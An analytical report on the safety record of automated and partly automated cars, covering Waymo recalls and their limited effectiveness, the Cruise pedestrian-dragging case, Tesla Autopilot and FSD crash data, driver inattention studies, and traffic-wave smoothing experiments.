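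Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's first known case was on September 22, and the company finished updating all 3,067 affected cars eight weeks later, on November 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports, though, that one car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

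Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were arriving or leaving, according to Education Week (2026).

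At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did.

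In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. That could happen even if each car broke the rule much less often after the update, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while later incidents could accumulate over a longer period and across a growing fleet. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The update may have helped, but incidents continued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

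### Closed freeway lanes

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, eight days after another car had done the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognize construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

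These 13 incidents happened within 38 days, or about one every three days. If they had been unrelated, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been roughly 1 in 12 million. The cars failed together because they ran the same software and met the same kind of closure. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a couple in San Francisco was riding in a Waymo in May when it sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

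Waymo updated its cars between June 16 and June 29. The update was meant to help them recognize construction zones, give those zones more weight, and slow down if they might be in one. But Wilkins reports that the cars still entered closed lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and that three more entered a closure a few days after Waymo made another update on November 6. If those were the three cars near Burlingame, Sataua's date of November 5 would instead put them just before the second update.

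California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were present in the zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that the incidents near Burlingame involved no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in other markets, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

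Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, so they would not have included even a serious crash in one of these zones. The company's excellent record on city streets therefore does not address the DMV's concern.

### Floods, blackouts and emergency scenes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all 3,791 cars in the fleet could slow without stopping when they met floodwater on higher-speed roads. Better sensors would not have helped, because the fault was in how the car responded to water it had already detected.

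Waymo had no permanent fix ready. On the same day, it restricted when and where its cars could drive if floods were likely. In May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with its cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

Automated cars can also fail together because they all rely on the same support. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled and blocked streets. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the blackout produced so many at once that staff fell behind.

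Suppose a company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute from its cars. If the cars normally send 10, none of them waits long. If a blackout raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, even though each car is working as designed. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Waymo said it would update its cars to take account of power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

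Stalled cars matter most when they block emergency vehicles. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Claims Journal. The letter described cars that entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Drunk drivers do some of these things too, but a sober driver can usually understand a firefighter shouting at him to move.

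### Speed near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. By Waymo's account, she ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo said that, based on its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

As in Waymo's other simulations, the model driver starts at the Waymo's speed, and a slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it from about 16 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 16²).

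The human driver in Waymo's model reacts later than the automated car, but would still have stopped in time from about 13 mph if they braked as hard as Waymo's researchers assume attentive drivers do. A parent driving past the parked cars at 12 mph might therefore have avoided hitting the girl.

Driving at 17 mph isn't reckless, and many people would have gone faster. The case is good evidence that the car reacts quickly, but weaker evidence that it drives carefully enough near a school. If its speed was too high for the conditions, other Waymos would probably drive too fast near other schools too. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are investigating.

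### Aggression as a design choice

Some of the faults of automated cars look like impatience. An automated car that stops for a school bus and then pulls around it seems to be in a hurry, even if the cause is software meant to make it drive considerately. In November 2026, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a Bay Area freeway.

Waymo has also deliberately made its cars more assertive. The recall filing does not link that decision to the school bus fault, but both come from the same trade-off, because a car that never gets in anyone's way must sometimes go when a more cautious car would wait.

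Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a human must supervise, lets customers choose a driving profile called "Mad Max" that goes faster and changes lanes more often than the milder ones. An aggressive driver who buys such a car can select that profile and keep some of his driving style. The evidence on Waymo's robotaxis shows no similar option, but a company competing for passengers in a hurry might be tempted to offer one.

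Designers can also remove a safeguard. Uber had disabled the factory-installed emergency braking on the Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, as Chen and colleagues recount.

A regulator could check for aggressive driving by requiring companies to report how often their cars speed, follow closely or cut in. If it relied on crash counts alone, it would discover an overly aggressive setting only after the setting had started to hurt people.

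### Cruise and Waymo

The clearest case of an automated car making a crash worse happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. A human driver who knew that someone was under the car would have stayed still, but the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

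Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its report to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and the company later admitted that the report was false. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash. Hiding the dragging was arguably worse than the software error, because people outside the company can't insist on a fix for a fault that all its cars share if the company hides it.

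Teoh and colleagues compared the kinds of crashes that the two companies' driverless cars had between 2021 and 2024. The table covers only the crashes they judged police-reportable or possibly so.

| Share of each company's crashes | Cruise (41 crashes) | Waymo (64 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | 78% | 39% |
| Where the speed limit was 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| Front of one car into the side of another | 29% | 17% |
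| Front-to-rear | 17% | 30% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car was the striking vehicle | 15% | 17% |

Cruise's cars may have had particular trouble at junctions and in reverse, but these percentages are shares of all crashes, not crashes per mile. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles and have two backing crashes, but one has 8 other crashes and the other has 18. Backing makes up 20 percent of the first fleet's crashes and 10 percent of the second's, although both fleets have the same rate of backing crashes. Cruise also drove mostly on slow streets in San Francisco, and the 12 percent in the table represents only five crashes.

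The researchers counted 38 of these crashes for Cruise in 2023 and 16 for Waymo, whose rate was 1.75 per million miles. There is no usable mileage for Cruise, but to match that rate it would have had to drive about 22 million driverless miles before it stopped driverless service in October, more than twice Waymo's total for the year. To match Waymo's higher San Francisco rate of 2.44, it would have needed about 16 million. Cruise probably had the worse crash rate, but its full mileage would be needed to confirm this.

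### Whether the fixes held

Supporters of automated driving reply that a company can correct a shared fault in every car at once. Waymo installed both the school bus update and the June freeway update across its fleet in about two weeks. The table shows how well its fixes have worked.

| Fault | Waymo's response | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | New software by November 17, 2025 | More violations and a new NHTSA inquiry |
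| Entering floodwater | Driving restrictions on April 20, 2026 | Service suspended in four cities in May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | New software by June 29, 2026 | At least eight more entries and a California ban |
| Mishandling police hand signals | New software by November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

Waymo recalled its cars over how they respond to police hand signals after a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo filed that recall on November 19, along with a second over closed freeway lanes, a problem it was still working to fix. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Roads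 & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* had counted the June recall as the fleet's sixth.

None of the three older responses fully solved its problem. Each may have made the fault less common, but that is hard to judge without knowing how often Waymo's cars met school buses, floods and closed lanes before and after the response. The problems are hard to fix partly because faults with the same result can have different causes. For example, a software update that keeps a car waiting behind a school bus does not stop a remote assistant from telling it to go.

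Taking the cars off the affected roads is more dependable than updating them, if the restriction is broad enough. A company can pull its whole fleet off freeways within hours, whereas many people with suspended licenses keep driving. But passengers lose their ride, perhaps on a stormy night when some of them should not be driving themselves.

The harm from these faults has been small compared with the harm Waymo's cars have avoided. The school bus violations and freeway entries led to no reported injuries. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers predicts. A shared fault could cancel out that benefit in a single day only if it made nearly one in five of Waymo's 4,488 cars injure someone. No recorded fault has come close to that, although a single car that hit a road crew or a group of schoolchildren could kill several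 people. So the claim that automated cars add no comparable harm holds for Waymo so far, but not yet for companies that have shorter records or are less open about their failures.

The repeated failures are a good reason not to let a company decide alone whether a fault has been fixed. California now requires Waymo to show that its fixes work before its driverless cars return to the state's freeways. The same rule could apply to driving around school buses, with tests of the remote staff as well as the software.

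## What happens when a poor driver supervises a partly automated car

Most automation sold to the public is partial. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it, according to IIHS (2024). A poor driver who buys such a car has to supervise the system.

In Philadelphia in 2024, a Ford running BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system, hit stationary vehicles, and two people died. The NTSB found that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone. The driver had relied too much on the system and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, a speed that Ford's system allowed. In San Antonio the same year, another Ford using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators found no record that the driver or the system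 braked or steered just before either crash (NTSB (2026)).

Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." If so, the system worked as Ford designed it, but that design relied on the driver to pay attention, and the driver in Philadelphia was drunk.

### Backup and takeover

With automatic emergency braking, the human drives and the device brakes only when a collision is close. Partial automation reverses these roles, so the system controls the steering and speed, and the human has to notice when it is about to fail.

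When a person drives and an automated device serves as a backup, the number of crashes depends on how often the driver makes a dangerous error and how many of those errors the device misses. When the system drives and a person supervises, the number depends on how often the system needs the person to intervene and how many of those moments the person misses.

The table uses the mixed town's rates of 2 crashes per million miles for careful drivers and 22 for poor drivers. It assumes that emergency braking prevents half of all crashes, which is generous, and that the driver of a partly automated car must step in to prevent a crash 20 times per million miles.

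| Driver | Driving by hand | With emergency braking | Supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and watches the system closely | 2 | 1 | 1 (misses 5% of rescues) |
| Careful, but gets bored supervising | 2 | 1 | 4 (misses 20%) |
| Poor | 22 | 11 | 11 (misses 55%) |

Emergency braking prevents eleven times as many crashes per mile for the poor driver as for the careful one, without requiring either to change. Supervising a partly automated car is less dependable. It makes the bored driver twice as dangerous, and it helps the poor driver only if the system is good enough. If the car needed the driver to intervene 60 times per million miles, the poor driver would crash 33 times in that distance, more than when driving by hand.

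Improving the system may not help as much as its makers expect, because a driver who rarely has to intervene stops watching. If the car needed the driver to intervene half as often, but the bored driver failed to do so in twice as large a share of cases, the crash rate would stay at 4.

### What crash records show

Crash data support the distinction. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates in 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with different equipment.

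| Equipment | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| Those plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation | 62% lower |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and ProPILOT Assist adds steering to keep the car centered in its lane. Cars with ProPILOT at first appeared to have about 17 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with adaptive cruise control alone (0.38 ÷ 0.46 = 0.83).

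But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. Cicchino also found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and that the cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. So something other than the automation probably explains much of the gap. In BMWs, she found no significant effect of partial automation on crashes in which the car left its lane.

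Insurance data show the same pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works alongside IIHS, found that Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT did not reduce claims further. The reduction is much smaller than the 49 percent because claims cover many kinds of crash that emergency braking doesn't address. An earlier HLDI bulletin had concluded from early evidence that ProPILOT was preventing crashes, but it called for more research into how.

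David Harkey of IIHS now compares partial automation to "power windows or heated seats." The comparison may be unfair to newer systems, since the cars in these studies were five to eleven years old by 2024. The researchers also couldn't tell whether anyone had switched the automation on before a crash. Partial automation could make careful supervisors safer and careless ones more dangerous, and still have an average effect near zero.

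The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger, but it covers only one kind of crash. Cicchino found no significant effect from lane departure prevention, so a drunk driver who drifts off the road has less protection than one who fails to brake.

### How drivers learn to stop watching

Drivers become less attentive as they get used to supervising a partly automated car. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they were at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which originally gave lower ones. The researchers corrected them after finding errors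 in how they had coded the video.

A larger study followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks each, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). While the system was on, the third group spent more than 30 percent of the time on these activities. Some drivers may have switched it on because they already wanted to use their phones, but two of the groups also became more distracted over the month.

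In a companion study, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored attention by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles, and about half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

Between the first and fourth weeks, first warnings per mile rose by 26 percent, while escalations to louder alarms fell by 64 percent. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings, because they had learned how quickly a nudge of the wheel would stop one. A company that counted only escalations might therefore wrongly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

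One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the system's 16 lockouts by repeatedly ignoring its alarms. Poor supervision may therefore be as unevenly spread among drivers as poor driving, but 14 people are too few to measure how unevenly.

### The Autopilot recall

Federal investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

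In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph, a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds, and a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard could stop in about 400 feet. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

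Partial automation also made possible a mistake that drivers of ordinary cars can't make. In 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The cars kept their speed with nobody steering, and 43 of them crashed within five seconds.

The review lacks mileage data, so it can't show whether Autopilot raised the crash rate, though it does show that many drivers failed to supervise the system, which was the task left to them. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver.

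Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and made the warnings more prominent, among other changes. It had updated almost 99 percent of the cars by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). But the agency had already opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, after finding 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers are probably least likely to choose such a safeguard when they need it most.

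A newer inquiry covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which handles city streets as well as highways. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. These conditions impaired the cameras, but the system warned the driver only just before impact or not at all. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. A drunk driver has little chance of preventing a crash after such a late warning, though a sober one might.

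### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla reaches a far more favorable conclusion. Its chief financial officer claimed in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the company later claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Reuters (2026) found several problems with these comparisons:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag opened, but counted other people's if a tow truck removed a vehicle. A statistician who compared airbag crashes on both sides found that Teslas with FSD or Autopilot on went about three times as far between crashes, not ten.
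- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8.
- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

Tesla replies that tow-away crashes are the closest match in the available federal data to the severity of the crashes it tracks. But the same data also show which crashes involved an airbag opening. Tesla's better argument is that FSD also does well compared with Teslas that people drive themselves. That comparison avoids the mismatch in crash definitions and much of the mismatch in age.

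Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared to win approval in Europe, gives detailed figures. The Dutch vehicle authority took part in an audit of the crash data. The table shows major collisions, mostly those in which an airbag opened, per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars all had emergency braking and other active safety features.

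| Road | Driven manually | With FSD | Reduction | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% | 46% | 63% |
| Major through road | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% | 10% | 11% |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Local street | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% | 11% | 4% |

Drivers use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarest. Across all roads combined, the crash rate with FSD is 61 percent lower than with manual driving. At the manual rates for the types of road where people used FSD, there would have been about 753 major collisions. There were 382, which is 49 percent fewer. Road type therefore explains some of the apparent benefit, but not all of it.

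Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. These differences can skew the comparison because drivers decide when to turn the system on. Suppose a tenth of the miles on a road are ten times as risky as the rest, and drivers always handle those miles themselves. If an ordinary mile has a risk of 1 whether a person or FSD is driving, manual driving averages at least 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), while FSD averages 1. FSD would look at least 47 percent safer even if it prevented no crashes.

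Real drivers are unlikely to choose so perfectly, so FSD may well prevent some crashes. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's latest hardware, while the manual group appears to include older cars. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that severe crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that outsiders can't check the results because Tesla redacts its federal crash reports. He thinks a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD makes driving more dangerous.

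Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only how safely drivers and the system perform together on average. If careful owners catch nearly all of FSD's mistakes and a few drunk or sleepy ones catch hardly any, the average could improve a great deal without any improvement among the worst drivers. Tesla publishes no separate crash rate for impaired supervisors.

Tesla's closest evidence concerns fatigue. On highways, cabin cameras detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. Supervising may be less tiring than driving, as Tesla argues. But the comparison doesn't account for the time of day, and a driver who isn't tired can still be distracted by a phone.

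### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera that follows the driver's eyes should be harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel. But IIHS gave a poor score to nearly all the carmakers' safeguards it rated, according to Motor1's *Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists*. The NTSB wants cameras to add up short glances away from the road and to distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of the windshield (*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*).

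How the car behaves after warning a driver matters as much as how well it detects inattention. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD change lanes even when it has just warned the driver to pay attention. Tesla argues that this is rare, because only 2.5 percent of the 513 million FSD lane changes in North America over two months came within seven seconds of a warning. But that is still about 13 million lane changes. The low percentage also doesn't prove that drivers were attentive the rest of the time, since the volunteers in the IIHS study learned to satisfy the car's attention monitoring without watching the road.

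Cameras are most useful when a driver falls asleep or passes out. If a Tesla driver stops responding, FSD slows the car to a stop. A car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but stopping is still safer than what an ordinary car would do, which is keep going until it hit something.

A drunk driver may look at the road well enough to pass an attention test and still react too late, and cameras can't yet reliably detect drunkenness. Locking inattentive people out of the system, as Autopilot did in the IIHS study, could backfire unless it also keeps them from driving, because a drunk driver who loses the automation halfway home may drive the rest of the way by hand.

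### The driver who would have driven drunk anyway

Supporters of supervised systems can reply that drunk people drive whether or not their car has such a system. For someone already set on driving home drunk, a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance is probably safer than one that doesn't. This is plausible for a good system on a simple road, but less so if the driver controls the speed, as in Philadelphia, or chooses one of Tesla's aggressive driving profiles.

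It is harder to estimate how many more people would drive drunk because they trusted the car. Suppose the residents of a town make 1,000 drunk-driving trips a year, and partial automation halves the risk of a crash on each. If the number of trips stays the same, drunk-driving crashes fall by half. If it rises to 1,500, they fall by only a quarter, and if it passes 2,000, there are more crashes than before. The extra trips would come from people who used to take a taxi, ride with a friend or stay where they were.

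Koopman points to ample anecdotal evidence that drunk drivers already rely on FSD, but anecdotes can't show whether those drivers would otherwise have stayed off the road. Marketing may influence the decision to drive. Reuters reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, although Tesla still tells drivers on its website to supervise the car at all times.

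Nobody has measured how much partial automation lowers the risk of a drunk-driving trip or how many such trips it encourages. Federal rules don't require these systems to record data in a crash. The NTSB has recommended requiring both this recording and automatic crash notification. Researchers could then match the records with drivers' blood alcohol tests to see how often drunk drivers who crashed had been relying on the automation.

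## Whether automated cars protect people from the bad drivers who remain

Automated cars will share the road with human drivers for decades, and some of those drivers will be drunk, tired or reckless. An automated car can protect people from these drivers by avoiding crashes they would otherwise cause, or by getting them to drive better. Waymo's record contains good evidence that its cars avoid such crashes at intersections, but little evidence that they avoid rear-end crashes. The evidence that automated cars improve other people's driving is thin, and some studies suggest they make it worse.

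### Crashes that someone else starts

Waymo's crash counts ignore fault, which Waymo says is a legal question, but we can still partly work out from them whether its cars avoid other drivers' mistakes. Suppose one driver starts each two-car crash and the other has to respond. Human drivers as a group then start the crash in half of their involvements and respond in the other half. A car that never started a crash, but was no better than people at avoiding other drivers' mistakes, would be in about half as many crashes as human drivers. A car in far fewer than half as many is probably avoiding other drivers' mistakes too.

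The next table applies this test to Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Crash type | Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Half of that | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Injury | 404 | 202 | 15 |
| Intersection | Airbag opened | 241 | 121 | 12 |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | Injury | 68 | 34 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | Injury | 169 | 85 | 88 |
| Front-to-rear | Airbag opened | 57 | 29 | 34 |

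Even if other drivers started all 15 intersection injury crashes, that is 93 percent fewer than the 202 that a car would have had if it had merely caused no crashes itself. The reduction is 90 percent using the airbag counts, which are not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars must therefore be avoiding many crashes that other people start at intersections, unless they encounter far fewer dangerous situations there than human drivers do.

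*Where ADS Crashes Differ* suggests one way automated cars may protect people from bad drivers. When two vehicles on crossing paths collided, the driverless car had already stopped in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65 and 6 percent. A stopped car adds no speed of its own to a crash, and stopping presumably prevents other crashes altogether.

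The calculation can't fully separate the benefit of handling other drivers' mistakes well from the benefit of making none, because many crashes happen only when two drivers make mistakes. Suppose one driver runs a red light and another, crossing on green at 15 mph over the limit, can't stop in time. A robotaxi in the second driver's place might stop in time because it was keeping to the limit.

The independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Teoh and colleagues combined side-impact and angle crashes and counted 23 for Waymo, 61 percent fewer than the roughly 59 expected at the human rate. The confidence interval for that reduction runs from 41 to 74 percent, so it includes the 50 percent that a car would achieve just by never being at fault. Their study covered less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's own count and included crashes that injured nobody.

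The Waymo was judged not to be the main contributor in 54 of its 64 police-reportable crashes. It was standing still before 28 of the 64. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 172 crashes with at least one other vehicle, and someone else would have started roughly 86 of those. If other people started all 54, Waymo had about 37 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. The judgments rest on the companies' own accounts. If those accounts left out some of Waymo's mistakes, other people started fewer than 54 of the crashes, and Waymo was better at avoiding such crashes than this estimate implies.

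In a simulated crash, researchers can choose whether the software replaces the driver who started the conflict or the one who had to respond. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Waymo's software avoided 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the responding driver.

### Rear-end and secondary crashes

Waymo's front-to-rear results are close to those expected of a car that never hit anyone but was struck from behind as often as a human-driven car. If the 88 injury crashes split as they did in the IIHS study, where Waymos struck another vehicle in 2 crashes and were struck in 13, other drivers ran into a Waymo in about 76 of them, compared with 85 at the human rate. The same comparison for airbag crashes gives almost equal counts. Most of the 48 percent reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes therefore seems to come from Waymos following other vehicles carefully.

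Teoh and colleagues report a better figure, a 40 percent lower rate of being rear-ended, but it is based on only those 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent below the human rate to 3 percent above it, so the study doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are rear-ended less often than human-driven cars.

Neither dataset shows people hitting Waymo's cars from behind more often than human-driven ones, despite complaints that automated cars cause such crashes by braking abruptly. Waymo says its counts include crashes in which its car stopped unexpectedly and another vehicle hit it. But a car could prevent some rear-end crashes by slowing early and cause others by stopping for no good reason, and the total wouldn't show how many of each there were.

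Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars had stopped 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking by driverless cars, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. Researchers would need to know how hard each car braked in the last few seconds before impact and whether it had a reason to.

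Secondary crashes, in which a vehicle gets caught up in a collision that began between others, are a more direct test of whether a car can avoid a crash. Waymo's cars had 23 that injured someone, compared with 55 expected, a 59 percent reduction. They had 19 in which an airbag opened, compared with 30 expected, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 37 and the reduction would be 38 percent, close to the 37 percent reduction in airbag crashes. A car waiting in a queue has little room to move when another vehicle spins toward it. Waymo's cars probably avoid some secondary crashes, but much less reliably than they avoid crashes at intersections.

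### How one steady car can calm a traffic jam

An automated car might also make the people behind it drive better. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backward along the road. These waves can start without a crash, a merge or any other obstacle.

A car can absorb a traffic wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 20 mph and ten seconds at 10 mph. A follower who holds a steady 15 mph covers the same distance in the same time. The gap between them grows by about 73 feet while the leader is fast, then shrinks by the same amount while it is slow. Everyone behind the steady car can hold 15 mph too. However, the steady car needs about 73 feet of extra road ahead of it, and a driver in the next lane may move into that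 space.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 cars on a single-lane circle about 850 feet around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap. Stop-and-go waves appeared within 79 seconds. The researchers then let a computer control the speed of one car while a person still steered it.

The best results came when the controlled car aimed for 17 mph, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. The standard deviation of speeds fell by 81 percent compared with when the wave was present. Hard braking fell from about 14 times per car per mile to 0.2, fuel use fell by 43 percent, and 14 percent more cars passed each hour. When the researchers raised the target to 18 mph, the controlled car kept catching up with the one ahead, and a wave returned.

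In a second run, a trained human driver followed the same strategy and cut hard braking by 76 percent. The benefit therefore comes from steady driving, which people can learn, though automation makes it easier to keep up. An automated car that copied the speed of the car ahead would not provide this benefit.

In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which has the lane changes, exits and trucks that a circular track lacks. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) describes the five-day test, which used 100 partially automated cars. The cars ran several different control programs, according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*.

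*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the result for one of those cars, a Toyota RAV4 in the morning rush hour. A network of 276 roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles around it. The researchers compared traffic behind the car with traffic ahead of it, which the car could not have influenced.

| Distance behind the car | Change in speed variance |
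|---|---|
| Up to 400 meters (a quarter of a mile) | −52% |
| Up to 800 meters | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 meters | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 meters | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 meters | +5% |

The 52 percent reduction in variance corresponds to a reduction of about 31 percent in standard deviation, the measure used for the ring road, where the reduction was 81 percent. The effect is still impressive for one car on a four-lane freeway, but it comes from a single wave on one morning. Waves also grow and fade on their own, so the car may not have caused all of the difference between the traffic ahead of it and the traffic behind it. The controller could switch off when another car cut in closely, and the human driver then had to restore the gap before switching it back on.

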